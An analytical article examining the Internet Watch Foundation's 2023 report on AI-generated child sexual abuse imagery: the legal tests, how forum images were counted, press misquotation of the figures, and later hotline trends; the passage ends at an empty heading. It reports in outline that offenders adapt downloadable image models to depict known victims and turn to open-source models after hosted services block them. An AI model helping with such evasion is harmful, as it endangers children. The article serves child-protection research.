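# The Internet Watch Foundation's October 2023 report on AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery

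## Who published the report, and why

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds child sexual abuse imagery on the internet and works to get it taken down. On 25 October 2023 it published *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery*, its first report on such imagery made with artificial intelligence. The report mostly concerns text-to-image models, which turn a written description into a picture. Its main study examined one forum on the dark web, the part of the web that search engines do not index. IWF analysts judged 2,978 AI images from a single month on the forum to be criminal under UK law. The IWF uses the term AI CSAM (AI child sexual abuse material) for criminal images or videos of children that AI has generated or edited.

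The report also makes eight recommendations to the government, the police, regulators and technology companies, so it is advocacy as well as evidence. Anyone who cites it needs to know what kind of organisation counted the images, and under which laws.

### The IWF and its hotline

The internet industry set up the IWF in 1996, after talks between government departments, the Metropolitan Police and internet service providers about who should receive and trace public complaints. It still depends on industry money. The IWF's *Trustees’ Report & Financial Statements* (2024) lists more than 200 member companies, in fee bands from £1,000 to £80,000 or more. The Charity Commission's register entry, *Internet Watch Foundation*, puts total income for the year to March 2024 at £6.95 million, including a government grant of £370,000, about 5 per cent of the total. Going into 2023, the IWF's named funders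 also included Nominet, which runs the .uk domain registry, and charitable bodies such as the Oak Foundation.

The IWF therefore depends on the sector to which it addresses some of its recommendations. It also supplies that sector with blocking lists and other services against the material it reports on. These facts don't show that its count is biased, but the IWF is best cited as a supplier and campaigner rather than as a statistics office.

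Its hotline takes reports from the public and from bodies such as police forces and member companies. Since 2014 it has also had legal permission to search for the imagery. Analysts assess every report by hand; in 2023 they assessed 392,665 and took action on 275,652 webpages. Searches are far more productive than outside reports. In 2025, according to IWF's *Where Our Reports Come From*, analysts acted on nearly all of the 287,273 reports from their own searches, but on only 15 per cent of the 153,485 from external sources. The public often reports adult performers whom a site presents as younger than they are, and many reported pages are empty by the time an analyst opens them.

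When analysts confirm an image, they turn it into a hash, a digital fingerprint that lets companies recognise and block copies. If the page is on a British server, the IWF checks with the police and then sends the host a takedown notice, according to IWF's *How we assess & remove content*. If the page is hosted abroad, the IWF goes through that country's hotline or, where none exists, through the National Crime Agency and Interpol. In 2025 more than 99 per cent of what the IWF found was hosted abroad.

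The IWF may not investigate peer-to-peer networks, in which it includes end-to-end encrypted chats, or most content behind a paywall. The police handle those areas. Police partners shared intelligence about them for the October report, but its concrete examples come from the ordinary public web and the dark web. The IWF had no way to count what people exchanged privately in 2023.

### Two laws and the test that divides them

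AI CSAM was already criminal in 2023, under statutes that Parliament passed well before text-to-image models were widely available. The Protection of Children Act 1978 makes it an offence to take, make, distribute or show an indecent photograph of a child, or to possess one with a view to distributing or showing it. An amending Act of 1994 extended these offences to "pseudo-photographs", with effect from February 1995. Section 7 of the 1978 Act defines a pseudo-photograph as an image, however made, "which appears to be a photograph". The law treats such an image as showing a child if it conveys the impression of a person under 18, even if no real child exists.

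The IWF's summary of this Act is slightly imprecise because it lists possession among the offences without qualification. Simple possession falls under a different statute, section 160 of the Criminal Justice Act 1988, as the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) explains in its guidance for prosecutors, *Indecent and Prohibited Images of Children*. This does not affect the IWF's figures.

The Coroners and Justice Act 2009 covers images that do not look like photographs, such as drawings and cartoons. It calls them prohibited images and makes possessing them an offence in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. The threshold is higher than for photographs and pseudo-photographs. According to the official notes to the Act, a prohibited image must be pornographic, have content that falls within a statutory list, and be grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise obscene. Images of imaginary children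 are also covered. The maximum sentence is three years. For photographs and pseudo-photographs, the Sentencing Advisory Panel's *The Panel's Advice to the Court of Appeal* gave the maximum as ten years for making or distributing and five for possession.

The 2009 Act excludes indecent photographs and pseudo-photographs, so an image cannot fall under both the Act and the law on those photographs. Which one applies usually depends on how the image looks. The CPS tells prosecutors to treat an image as a photograph if it would look like one when printed, however it was made.

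Since 2008 the 1978 Act has also covered images derived from a photograph or pseudo-photograph, even if the result is neither. An AI edit of a real picture could therefore fall under the stricter Act despite looking like a drawing, a possibility that the IWF's simple division into realistic and unrealistic images leaves out.

The distinction affects where the IWF can act, as well as the criminal charge. The IWF acts against photographic material anywhere in the world, but against non-photographic material only on UK servers. IWF's *Non-photographic child sexual abuse* records 280 reports of such imagery in 2023, none of which analysts traced to a UK host, and no UK takedown since 2016. Few other countries ban these images, so the IWF puts their addresses on a list that companies can choose to block. The October report repeatedly uses the word "actionable", which the IWF defines as criminal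 under UK law, so that it can seek an image's removal. In practice, the IWF usually can't get prohibited non-photographic images removed from foreign servers.

Analysts also grade images by severity, using three categories that the Sentencing Council, which writes guidelines for judges, drew up for indecent photographs of children. IWF's *Our MOU, the law and assessing content* gives the definitions, in force since April 2014:

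- **Category A**, the most serious grade, covers penetrative sexual activity, sadism and any sexual activity with an animal.
- **Category B** covers sexual activity without penetration.
- **Category C** takes in every remaining image that the law counts as indecent.

The grade depends on what an image depicts. How realistic it is, and how old the child appears to be, play no part.

An IWF assessment carries some official weight. All IWF analysts hold a grading certificate run by the National Crime Agency, according to the organisation's *Who we are*, and a memorandum between the CPS and the police chiefs' council recognises the IWF's role. But an assessment is not a court ruling, and the IWF pointed out in October 2023 that UK courts had not yet tested how a judge would treat AI-generated pseudo-photographs. It said a judge might pass a lighter sentence on the ground that no actual child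 had been harmed.

### From seven web addresses to a report

The IWF began recording AI cases in May 2023. Between 24 May and 30 June its analysts examined 29 reported web addresses and confirmed AI CSAM at seven of them, including material in Categories A and B. In a statement of 18 July the IWF (2023) called on the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, to make the threat his top priority when he hosted the first global AI summit later that year. (The IWF's October press release dates this first alarm to June, so anyone citing it should go by the July statement.)

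Seven confirmed addresses were little evidence on which to appeal to a prime minister, and the IWF acknowledged that the numbers were small. Its chief executive, Susie Hargreaves, said that it was not yet seeing the images "in huge numbers", and Chris Farrimond of the National Crime Agency spoke of "a handful of cases". Seven is also not a count of images, because one address can hold many, some of them AI-generated and some not. Analysts did not confirm the other 22 addresses, but a confirmation rate of about one in four is normal for reports from outside the IWF, so this does not suggest a false alarm. In 2025 the IWF put the accuracy of its external reports at 25 per cent when it included duplicates.

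In July, the IWF was worried about where the technology was heading. Dan Sexton, its chief technical officer, feared that analysts and police would spend their time trying to identify children who did not exist, while real victims "fall between the cracks". To learn more, the IWF stopped relying on what people reported and searched for the imagery itself. Hargreaves later described the result, in IWF's *AI must be a force for good* (2023), as "a mini-study to see how bad this actually was".

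The IWF deliberately published the report a week before the government's AI Safety Summit, which was due to open at Bletchley Park on 1 November. Hargreaves wrote in the foreword that the summit made it the right time for a more thorough look. The IWF's first recommendation was for the summit.

However, the UK government's public introduction to the summit, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), gave the event's focus as "frontier AI", meaning highly capable general-purpose models. It singled out two kinds of risk, misuse (for example, in biological or cyber attacks) and loss of control over advanced systems. Ministers left misinformation, bias and mass automation to other processes, and the introduction did not mention child sexual abuse. The government's discussion paper for the summit, *Frontier AI*, set aside narrow systems, which perform only a small range of tasks, and gave an image generator as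 one example. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* quoted Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, who had objected in July that the term "frontier model" excluded existing models from regulation.

In its main argument for attention, the IWF wrote that much of the debate driving AI regulation centres on hypothetical or long-term dangers, such as synthetic viruses or a superintelligence, whereas AI CSAM "is different because it is happening now". Hargreaves repeated the point in the press release, IWF's *‘Worst nightmares’ come true* (2023).

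The argument that the harm had already arrived is sound, because the images existed and broke laws already in force, and neither fact depended on a forecast. But it doesn't establish the scale of the problem. In the same report, the IWF called AI CSAM a small proportion of its normal work and said that time would tell whether "this trickle becomes a flood". Its sense of urgency also rested partly on its own prediction that image quality would only improve. The present harm is no reason to think later harms are unlikely, and the IWF did not claim that it was.

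The IWF also had to answer people who say that generated images hurt nobody. It replied that offenders were generating new images of known victims, that investigators might waste effort on fictitious children, and that the images gave offenders new ways to groom and coerce real children. These arguments do not depend on how viewing the images affects the viewer.

The foreword supports that further claim by citing a survey by the Finnish organisation Suojellaan Lapsia (Protect Children). In the survey, 52 per cent of respondents said they had felt afraid that viewing CSAM might lead them to sexual acts against a child, and 37 per cent said they had sought direct contact with a child after viewing it. These are self-reports about CSAM in general, so they cannot show that viewing caused the contact, or that AI images have the same effect as others.

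The government did address the subject at a fringe event to the summit, which the Home Office and the IWF held in London on 30 October. There the Home Secretary, Suella Braverman, called AI both a huge risk and an opportunity in tackling child sexual abuse. The Online Safety Act, the UK's new law on the duties of internet companies, had received Royal Assent on 26 October, the day after the report appeared.

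### What the document covers and leaves out

The report is just under 50 pages long. After the recommendations and a summary, it outlines how generative AI works, then covers where AI CSAM appears, how much of it the IWF found, how realistic it is, whether people sell it, what detection can do, and where UK law has gaps. It reproduces no AI CSAM, but does include redacted AI images of adults and some verbatim comments by offenders.

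The report does not cover non-consensual sexual images of adults, copyright, disinformation, bias, or the use of AI to produce terrorist or violent material. It also largely excludes chatbots and language models, even where offenders might use them to groom or coerce children. It is therefore the wrong source for claims about AI and child abuse in general. It contains little about video because, in October 2023, the IWF had seen only the first short examples.

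Some of the report's terms need care when quoted. The IWF uses "real CSAM" for material that AI has neither generated nor edited, and adds that the phrase should not diminish the seriousness of AI-generated or AI-edited material. It prefers "perpetrator" to "offender" or "criminal" because it is not a police body and does not want to assign guilt to individuals.

The report's cover is marked "public version", and the IWF explains in the introduction that it limited the information so that the text would not resemble a guide to making the material. Its analysts had already found offenders circulating such guides. Because of these limits, outsiders cannot use the public version to retrace exactly how the IWF reached its technical conclusions, and have to test them against other people's research.

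## How the images were counted and graded, and how the press reported the figures

Outsiders can check the forum study more easily than any other part of the report, because the IWF published a total for each stage of the count. These totals are consistent with one another. Most of the problems arose later, when people quoted the percentages without the number of images they were based on.

### From 20,254 images to 2,978

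The IWF tried to identify every AI image that users posted to one dark-web forum during September 2023, and counted 20,254. The total included images in threads that began that month and new images in older threads. Threads devoted to AI CSAM had 261,920 views, although one person can account for many views.

The IWF then set aside 9,146 images that either contained no children or were clearly not criminal. This left 11,108 that it judged most likely to be criminal. In its account of the study, the IWF did not explain who made this first selection or how long it took.

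Between 5 and 10 October, 12 analysts assessed the 11,108 images in a combined 87.5 hours, or about 28 seconds an image. They presumably rejected many images at a glance, moved quickly through similar images from the same batch, and spent longer on doubtful ones. Apparent age and resemblance to a photograph both call for judgement, and an estimated age cannot be checked when the child does not exist. The IWF did not report how often two analysts agreed on the same image, so readers cannot put a margin of error on the results.

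The analysts judged 2,562 images to be criminal pseudo-photographs and 416 to be prohibited images, which makes 2,978 criminal images in all. They discounted the other 8,130 and recorded one reason for each:

| Reason for discounting | Images | Share of discounted images |
|---|---|---|
| Child, no sexual activity | 4,340 | 53% |
| Non-photographic imagery | 1,634 | 20% |
| Outside the IWF's remit | 1,274 | 16% |
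| Adult, no sexual activity | 492 | 6% |
| Age in question | 390 | 5% |

The IWF expected police to place most or almost all of the 4,340 images in the largest group in a separate class for borderline images, which fall short of the legal threshold for indecency but which investigators may still want to note. It took the high number of non-criminal images as a sign of "a large appetite" for images of children without explicit sexual activity. That may be right, but the number may partly reflect the choice of forum, since the forum's users generally preferred milder material.

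Among the criminal images, 86 per cent looked enough like photographs to count as pseudo-photographs. The IWF added that most of the non-criminal images were realistic too, but this is harder to confirm from the published figures. The 416 prohibited images and the 1,634 that analysts discounted as non-photographic make up 18 per cent of the images assessed. The other 82 per cent may include more images that looked like drawings, because an analyst who discounted an image for showing no sexual activity had no need to record that it was also non-photographic. The 86 per cent figure is safer to cite because the analysts had to decide which law each criminal image fell under.

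### What each percentage is a percentage of

The IWF's headline figure of 27 per cent is the share of assessed images that were criminal. The 2,978 criminal images were about 15 per cent of all the AI images posted to the forum that month. Both figures are correct, but the higher one depends on how many images the IWF set aside before the assessment. Setting aside more of the images unlikely to be criminal would have raised it.

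The 15 per cent figure therefore describes the forum better, provided that the initial selection excluded no criminal images. Neither percentage applies to AI images in general, because the IWF chose a forum where people went to share CSAM.

The choice of base matters just as much for the other figures that people quote from the study:

| Images counted | Of 20,254 posted | Of 11,108 assessed | Of 2,978 criminal | Of 2,562 pseudo-photographs |
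|---|---|---|---|---|
| All criminal images (2,978) | 15% | 27% | – | – |
| Pseudo-photographs (2,562) | 13% | 23% | 86% | – |
| Category A (564) | 3% | 5% | 19% | 22% |
| Category C (1,439) | 7% | 13% | 48% | 56% |
| Apparent age 7 to 10 (1,372) | 7% | 12% | 46% | 54% |

The last three rows cover only pseudo-photographs. The IWF did not sort the 416 prohibited images by severity, age or sex, citing the limits of its remit. A figure such as "22 per cent were Category A" therefore applies only to the pseudo-photographs, and nobody knows the equivalent for all the criminal images.

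### Severity, age and the limits of one forum

Analysts placed 564 of the pseudo-photographs (22 per cent) in Category A, 559 (22 per cent) in Category B and 1,439 (56 per cent) in Category C. The IWF compared these figures with those in its annual report for 2022, which covered criminal content from the internet as a whole and put 20 per cent in Category A, 26 per cent in B and 54 per cent in C. The two sets of figures differ by no more than four percentage points in any category.

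In this comparison, the IWF found that its results closely matched CSAM in general. Other analyses had suggested that AI imagery tends towards the most extreme categories and the youngest children, and the IWF accepted that this might be true in some parts of the internet. The finding is one of the more useful in the report, partly because an organisation campaigning on the subject might have been expected to stress that AI imagery was more extreme.

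The comparison is still between one forum and a much wider body of material. A forum whose users prefer milder imagery might match the general pattern by accident, while another forum might produce a much more severe set. The match also hasn't held for AI video, which barely existed in 2023. According to IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026), analysts identified 3,443 AI videos in 2025 and placed 65 per cent of them in Category A.

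Analysts sorted the pseudo-photographs by apparent age, placing 2 in the band from birth to 2, 143 in 3 to 6, 1,372 in 7 to 10, 1,008 in 11 to 13, 37 in 14 to 15, and none in 16 to 17. The count for the oldest band may be too low, because analysts marked 390 images "age in question", the label they used when they could not tell whether an image showed a child or an adult. The IWF gave older teenagers as an example.

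The IWF named three limits to the study. It had surveyed only one forum, the images there tended to be milder and to show girls, and large batches of them came from "the same few perpetrators".

The last of these probably matters most for generalising from the study, because images from one person are likely to share that person's skill and preferences. Even in a sample of nearly 3,000 criminal images, a few prolific posters could have shifted the figures for realism, severity and age. The IWF's account of the study does not give the number of posters, so readers cannot tell how far this happened. The IWF said further research should test whether the findings held on a forum with different preferences.

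Later figures suggest that one result, the appearance of girls in 99.6 per cent of the pseudo-photographs, was not simply a product of the forum's leaning. When the hotline graded AI imagery from many other sites in 2024, 98 per cent of it showed girls, according to the 2024 edition of IWF's *AI-generated child sexual abuse*.

### Why the hotline had found so little

The forum total is much higher than the figures from the IWF's everyday work. Between May and October 2023, the hotline logged between 93 and 104 reports containing AI content, legal or not. The IWF gave a range because some pages disappeared before an analyst could look at them. Only 24 of the reports were actionable, and 15 of those contained AI CSAM. The 15 pages were on servers in eight jurisdictions, none of them the UK.

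The full-year total was also small. The 2023 edition of the IWF's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* lists 51 actioned reports, 42 of which contained realistic images. The 51 reports made up about one in every 5,400 webpages on which the IWF took action that year. The total excludes the forum study.

The hotline counts web addresses rather than images, so its 15 reports can't be compared with the forum's 2,978 images to conclude that the forum held 200 times as much material. In 2024 the hotline's 245 actioned AI reports contained 7,644 images, or about 31 per report. At that rate, the 15 reports from 2023 would have held fewer than 500 images, far below the forum's total for a single month.

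The IWF gave several reasons why its hotline might see little AI CSAM. People tend to share AI images in bulk, so a few addresses can account for many of them. The hotline also focuses its own searches on places where it expects to find large amounts of real CSAM, and searching more for AI images would have taken staff away from that work.

Analysts may also have handled realistic AI images without realising it. As of 2024, they recorded an image as AI-generated only if its source or its metadata (the information stored with the file) suggested it was. A convincing AI image on an ordinary abuse site could therefore be counted as a photograph.

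The hotline figure therefore probably understates the amount of AI CSAM on the open web, and the forum figure comes from a forum where the IWF already knew people were posting it. Neither figure is an estimate of how much existed in 2023. The IWF's description of AI CSAM as a small proportion of its normal work is well supported, as is its finding that people could post thousands of criminal images to one forum in a month.

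### How the IWF presented the figures to the press

The press release of 25 October was much more dramatic than the study. In its opening sentence, the IWF said it had discovered thousands of AI images showing children, some under two years old, subjected to "the worst kinds of sexual abuse". Yet the analysts had put 564 images in Category A, and only 1,123 in Categories A and B combined. Only two images fell in the youngest age band. All 2,978 images were criminal, and Category C is a serious offence too, but "thousands" is accurate only for the total, not for the most severe images.

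The release did not mention that 56 per cent of the pseudo-photographs were in Category C, which would have corrected this impression. It also left out the 20,254 images posted and began its count at 11,108, so a journalist who had only the release could not have worked out the 15 per cent figure.

Some of the wording invites a further mistake. After giving the totals of 2,978 and 2,562, the IWF wrote that more than one in five of "these images" were Category A and that more than half showed children aged seven to ten. Both statements are true of the 2,562 pseudo-photographs. A reader who applies them to the 2,978 criminal images gets two false statements, because the shares fall to 19 and 46 per cent. (The release also dates the study to "September 1 – September 31", a day too many.)

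Susie Hargreaves said in the release that the IWF was "seeing the numbers rise". The study could not show a rise because it covered a single month, and the seven web addresses from the early summer cannot serve as a baseline. NBC News' *More AI-generated child sex abuse material is being posted online* reported that a similar review in spring 2024 found 3,512 criminal images and videos.

The release was otherwise fair. It stated that the study had looked at a single forum, and its claim that most of the AI CSAM was realistic enough for the law to treat as real imagery matches the 86 per cent figure. It was more careful than the report in calling the most convincing images difficult to distinguish from real ones, since the report described them as indistinguishable even for trained analysts.

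### Thousands of images of real victims?

The release's headline stated that predators were "able to make thousands of new AI images of real child victims", a claim about what offenders could do. The IWF had evidence for this. It had found many AI images of known victims, and people sharing AI models they had adapted to reproduce particular children. One forum had just over 100 posts offering models adapted to produce CSAM, although the IWF had no remit to test whether the models worked.

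Analysts in the forum study sorted the pseudo-photographs by severity, age and sex, but did not record how many showed a real, identifiable child. The report's summary refers only to "many examples", so the number of known victims in the 2,978 criminal images is unknown.

The Press Association (PA), the British news agency, nevertheless reported the headline as a finding. Its story, published on the radio station LBC's website as *AI being used to create child abuse imagery, watchdog warns* (2023), opened with "Thousands of AI-generated images depicting real victims". Further down, it correctly gave the totals of 11,108, 2,978 and 2,562. A reader would naturally assume that these were the thousands of images of real victims, which the IWF had not claimed.

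Other coverage kept closer to the evidence. The Guardian's *AI-created child sexual abuse images ‘threaten to overwhelm internet’* (2023) referred to nearly 3,000 AI images that broke UK law, and treated the use of real victims' images as a separate point. The Associated Press's *Child sex abuse images generated by AI risk flooding the internet* (O'Brien and Hadero, 2023) began with a warning that the problem could become much worse without controls on AI tools, which was close to the report's own position that the flood was still a possibility. The Decoder's *Experts report alarming rise in AI-generated child pornography content* gave the whole sequence of figures, from 20,254 images down to the two criminal totals, which shows that the full figures were easy to find in the report.

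### Misquotations to watch for

*IWF warning over use of AI-generated abuse images*, a news report that the IWF reposted on its website, described thousands of images as "so realistic they are criminal". This misstates the law, because the 416 prohibited images were criminal even though they did not look like photographs.

The press release's framing also spread more widely than the study's breakdown of severity. Five days after publication, Munoz Aroca (2023) repeated the phrase about the "worst kinds of abuse" in a headline in *Global collaboration needed as thousands of AI-generated child sexual abuse images emerge*, written for the UK Safer Internet Centre, a partnership that includes the IWF.

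Age bands are also easy to misreport. The Christian charity CARE wrote in *AI generating images of child sexual abuse* (2023) that almost 1,400 of the images were of children under ten. The figure of 1,372 is for ages seven to ten, so it includes ten-year-olds and leaves out the 145 images of younger children. The total for children aged ten and under is 1,517.

The most consequential error is in an academic paper, from which later writers may well copy it. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) says that the IWF identified over 20,000 suspected AI-generated explicit images in one month, 27 per cent of them illegal under UK law. That percentage applies only to the 11,108 images that analysts assessed. The correct share of all 20,254 images posted is about 15 per cent. The paper's figures imply about 5,470 criminal images, nearly twice the number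 the analysts found. The word "explicit" is also doubtful, because analysts discounted 4,832 images that showed no sexual activity.

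## Checking the findings on realism and open-source models against later evidence

In October 2023 the IWF concluded that the best AI images had become indistinguishable from photographs, and that offenders overwhelmingly favoured open-source models, which anyone can download, run and alter on their own computer. People still cite both conclusions. The IWF also argued that AI CSAM harms children even when no child took part in making it. It has since published a second study of the same forum, as well as hotline figures up to mid-2026, so readers can now check much of this.

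### Realism: a legal test, not a blind trial

The IWF called an image realistic enough to treat as "real" CSAM if it appeared to be a photograph, which is the test in the Protection of Children Act. That test determines which law applies. An image can pass it and still contain a mistake, such as an extra finger, that lets a careful viewer or trained analyst recognise it as AI-generated.

To find out how well analysts can tell AI images from photographs, researchers would have to mix the two and ask analysts to sort them without knowing which were which. The IWF did not do this. Every image in the forum study came from a set that the IWF had already identified as AI-generated, and the analysts knew that.

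The IWF printed comments on realism from four analysts, who disagreed. One said that some images would be hard to tell from real photographs even for someone who knew the usual faults. A second called AI images "quite simple to spot", though likely to confuse the general public. A third worried that future images might be good enough to pass unnoticed, which suggests that most did not yet do so. Because the analysts disagreed and nobody had measured an error rate, the report's statement that the most convincing images are indistinguishable "even for trained IWF analysts" is best cited as the opinion of some analysts about the best examples.

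Between the IWF's first forum study and its second, *What has changed in the AI CSAM landscape?* (July 2024), the share of criminal images realistic enough to count as photographs hardly changed, going from 86 to 85 per cent. Among all the images analysts assessed, criminal or not, the share rose from 82 to 90 per cent. The whole rise comes from the images analysts judged not criminal, which the IWF had chosen differently in the two studies. In 2023 it assessed only the images most likely to be criminal, and in 2024 it assessed every distinct image it found. The 90 per cent figure therefore doesn't measure how much AI CSAM looks real, let alone how much would deceive an expert.

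Analysts' more recent comments are better evidence of improvement. They used to tell people that AI images looked overly polished. According to IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, this no longer applied in 2025, because many images were as grainy and badly lit as ordinary snapshots. IWF's *Harm without limits* (March 2026) reports that analysts no longer found irregularities apart from minor blurring, and could often recognise some of the imagery as synthetic only because they knew the victim and knew that the event had never happened. Videos with several people still had visible faults, mostly in the background.

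These impressions deserve weight because they come from people who see such material every day, but they were not tested in a blind trial. That gap matters more as image quality improves, because analysts still rely on source and metadata to label imagery as AI-generated. Without a blind trial, the IWF cannot estimate how many convincing AI-generated images it misses.

### Why open-source models are hard to police

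People can use a closed model only through its owner's service. The owner can keep sexual material out of the training data, block requests and see what users ask for. Once somebody has downloaded a model, its maker loses that control, because the model runs offline, the user can change it, and no company sees the requests or the results. The first chance to detect an image may come when someone shares it or the police seize the computer.

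In 2023 the IWF based its claim that offenders overwhelmingly use open-source models mainly on what offenders told one another on dark-web forums. They recommended open-source tools and complained that online services blocked their requests. These comments are more believable because they were not written for investigators. But the people who posted them had chosen forums that offered anonymity, and someone who got what they wanted from an ordinary website might never have posted there.

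The 2024 study added evidence of which models people used, as well as which ones they said they used. Of the 12,148 images assessed, 1,675 carried useful metadata, and 1,290 of those recorded the main model involved. In at least 897 cases, anyone could download that model. The IWF warned that these images probably came from the same few sets and the same few people, so the proportion may not hold for the rest of the forum.

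In 2026 the IWF still called open-source systems the "tool of choice" for offenders. Its analysts had seen offenders warn one another against cloud-based tools such as xAI's Grok Imagine for fear of being traced, and some forums banned users who tried them. The IWF attributed this attitude only to particular dark-web communities.

Hosted services play a larger part than the October report's emphasis suggests. The report covered "nudifying" services, which turn pictures of clothed people into fake nudes, and mentioned cases among schoolchildren in Spain and Denmark. In the year to March 2024, the IWF received 21 public reports about such sites and confirmed AI CSAM in two reports related to AI pornography generators. In 2025, according to the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, analysts came across companion sites, where users chat with simulated characters, that could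 also generate criminal images. Members of the public had found these sites through advertisements on mainstream social media.

Ministers were also paying attention to AI services by January 2026. In IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels* (2026), the Technology Secretary, Liz Kendall, said she had accelerated a ban on creating non-consensual AI-generated intimate images. Jess Phillips, the safeguarding minister, told technology companies that the government would force them to act if they did not. Neither minister named Grok or any other service, so their statements are not evidence that a particular product generated AI CSAM.

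The open-source finding holds for the dark-web forums that the IWF studied. It is too narrow to describe all AI CSAM, because some people now use a website instead of running a model themselves. The two categories can overlap, since the website's operator may be running an open-source model.

### Known victims and diverted investigators

The IWF's best evidence of harm concerns children whose abuse was already on record. In 2024 it described one web page with links to models that reproduced 128 named victims. One was a girl it calls Olivia, who was abused between the ages of three and eight and rescued years before the models appeared. She is now in her twenties, and the IWF says that offenders can still download models of her for free. Analysts can recognise these victims because they have been seeing the original photographs for years.

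A survivor may suffer just from knowing that strangers can make new pictures of her. The IWF cites a 2017 survey by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, in which nearly 70 per cent of survivors feared that someone who had seen their images would recognise them. The survey predates text-to-image models and concerned imagery of real abuse, but a realistic fake could plausibly cause the same fear.

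There is less evidence for the warning about wasted police time. In the same report that gave the warning, the IWF said that it was itself unlikely to refer a non-existent child to the police. Its analysts need identifying details such as a name, school or region before making a referral, and AI images would normally lack them.

The two statements are compatible. The IWF looks at imagery on the internet and passes on only the cases with a lead, while a police officer with a seized computer may have to examine everything on it, including thousands of images that the owner generated offline. The danger is real in principle for the police, but the IWF had no figures for the time they lost. The warning is best cited together with the low referral risk.

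Offenders can also do the opposite and pass off real abuse images as AI-generated. Police had found the first example by October 2023, and exposed it by checking the images against the UK's national database. The IWF wrote in 2026 that such claims were still limited.

In February 2025, a Europol-supported operation across 19 countries against a group that distributed fully AI-generated CSAM led to 25 arrests. Europol said the lack of national laws on such material had made the case exceptionally hard for investigators. This supports changing the law in those countries, but it does not show that officers had been searching for children who did not exist.

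### Why the foreword's survey cannot settle the question of contact offences

The foreword also claims that viewing this material leads people towards abusing children in person. This claim rests on the Finnish survey, in which 37 per cent reported seeking contact with a child after viewing CSAM and 44 per cent said that viewing it had made them think about doing so.

The survey, which had 5,171 respondents, dates from 2021, as the IWF notes in its 2026 report. Text-to-image models were not yet widely available then, so the answers are very unlikely to be about AI images.

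Even for ordinary CSAM, the figures show only that viewing the material and seeking contact often went together in this group. A strong sexual interest in children could explain both. The survey had no comparison group of similar people who had not viewed CSAM, which researchers would need to tell whether viewing itself makes people more likely to seek contact. Seeking contact is also a broader category than committing a contact offence.

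The IWF was more careful in the body of the October report than in the foreword. In the body, it called concrete knowledge of how people move into offending "elusive" and described its own evidence as anecdotal.

A more recent figure has a similar weakness. Vicky Young, who runs the Stop It Now helpline for people worried about their own behaviour, said in the IWF's January 2026 release that 91 per cent of callers who had accessed AI images had also seen images of real children. This counts against the idea that AI images keep people away from real ones, at least among those who contact the helpline. But it does not show which kind they saw first, or whether one led to the other. The IWF is right that there is no good evidence that AI CSAM is a safe substitute. The evidence that it causes contact offences is also weak, and the case for treating it as harmful is stronger when it is based on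 the harm to victims.

### The second count on the same forum

The IWF reviewed the forum again for the 30 days from 9 March to 7 April 2024. Users had posted 13,906 AI images, about a third fewer than in September 2023. After removing duplicates, 12 analysts spent 130.5 hours assessing the remaining 12,148 and judged 3,512 to be criminal, 18 per cent more than in the September review. They placed 32 per cent of the pseudo-photographs in Category A, up from 22 per cent. They also classified the legal images of children for the first time, and considered 2,980 of them (42 per cent) sexually exploitative.

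The forum had fewer AI images, but more of them were criminal. Some of the increase could be because analysts now looked at every image, including those that the first selection might have excluded. Removing duplicates would have lowered the count. Two separate months can't establish a trend, particularly on a forum where a few people post most of the large batches.

In its July 2024 update, the IWF also wrote that growth had been "gradual and not exponential". This was in a passage about reports to its hotline, though readers may take it as a judgment about the forum. In the year to March 2024, 375 reports contained AI content, and 70 of those contained AI CSAM. The IWF compared this with figures from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports, where generative AI featured in 4,700 of more than 36 million reports in 2023.

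In March 2026 the IWF's new chief executive, Kerry Smith, wrote that the volume and severity of AI imagery had "increased exponentially" since October 2023. Only some of the IWF's figures support this claim.

### One year, four different rates of growth

The hotline's figures for realistic AI CSAM in 2024 and 2025 show the difficulty:

| What the IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
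| Reports | 193 | 491 | up 154% |
| Images and videos together | 7,063 | 8,029 | up 14% |
| Still images | about 7,050 | 4,586 | down 35% |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | up about 265-fold |

All four rows describe the same hotline over the same two years. One report may cover a single image or hundreds, so the number of reports can rise while the number of images falls. A video counts as one item, like a still image, although it may take far more work to produce. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026) uses the 14 per cent figure, while its 2026 report gives the rise in videos as 26,385 per cent. The second figure is arithmetically correct, but it is so large mostly because there were only 13 videos the year before.

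(The 2024 total also varies a little between publications. The IWF's figure of 15,036 images and videos for the two years together implies 7,007 for 2024.)

The fall in still images is easy to miss because the IWF usually gives the combined total. Its analysts suspect that people moved from images to videos after several open-source video models came out in 2025, though the IWF does not record this. The IWF says its totals depend on where analysts search and what the public reports, and its *Annual Data & Insights Report 2025* (2026) warns against treating the findings as a measure of global prevalence.

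Half-year figures add to the confusion because the size of the increase depends on whether webpages or videos are counted. The Japan Times (2025) reported that the number of webpages rose 400 per cent, from 42 in the first half of 2024 to 210 in the first half of 2025, while the number of videos on them rose from two to 1,286.

At the end of September 2026 the IWF (2026) announced that it had found more AI images in the first six months of the year than in all of 2025. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, gave the totals as 6,310 and 4,512. The IWF's annual data put the 2025 figure at 4,586, which would make the increase 38 per cent. The six-month total is higher than the 2025 total on either figure. However, the comparison covers only still images, and 2025 was a low year for those. The 2024 total was roughly 7,050, so the first half of 2026 looks like a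 strong rebound followed by some growth, rather than part of a continuous rise.

Children made 420 reports in the first half of 2026 in which they believed someone had faked an image of them, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026). People can fake an image without AI, so these figures do not belong in a count of AI CSAM.

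The forum studies also don't fit into the hotline series. The IWF keeps them out of its report figures, and they come from a deliberate search of one forum for one month. The 2,978 images in September 2023 and 3,512 in spring 2024 are monthly counts of images on that forum, while the 8,029 in 2025 is a yearly count of images and videos from across the internet, so the three figures don't form a trend. The safe comparisons are between the two forum counts, and between hotline figures of the same type from one year to the next. Even then, a rise may partly reflect where analysts looked.

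### Two statements from 2023

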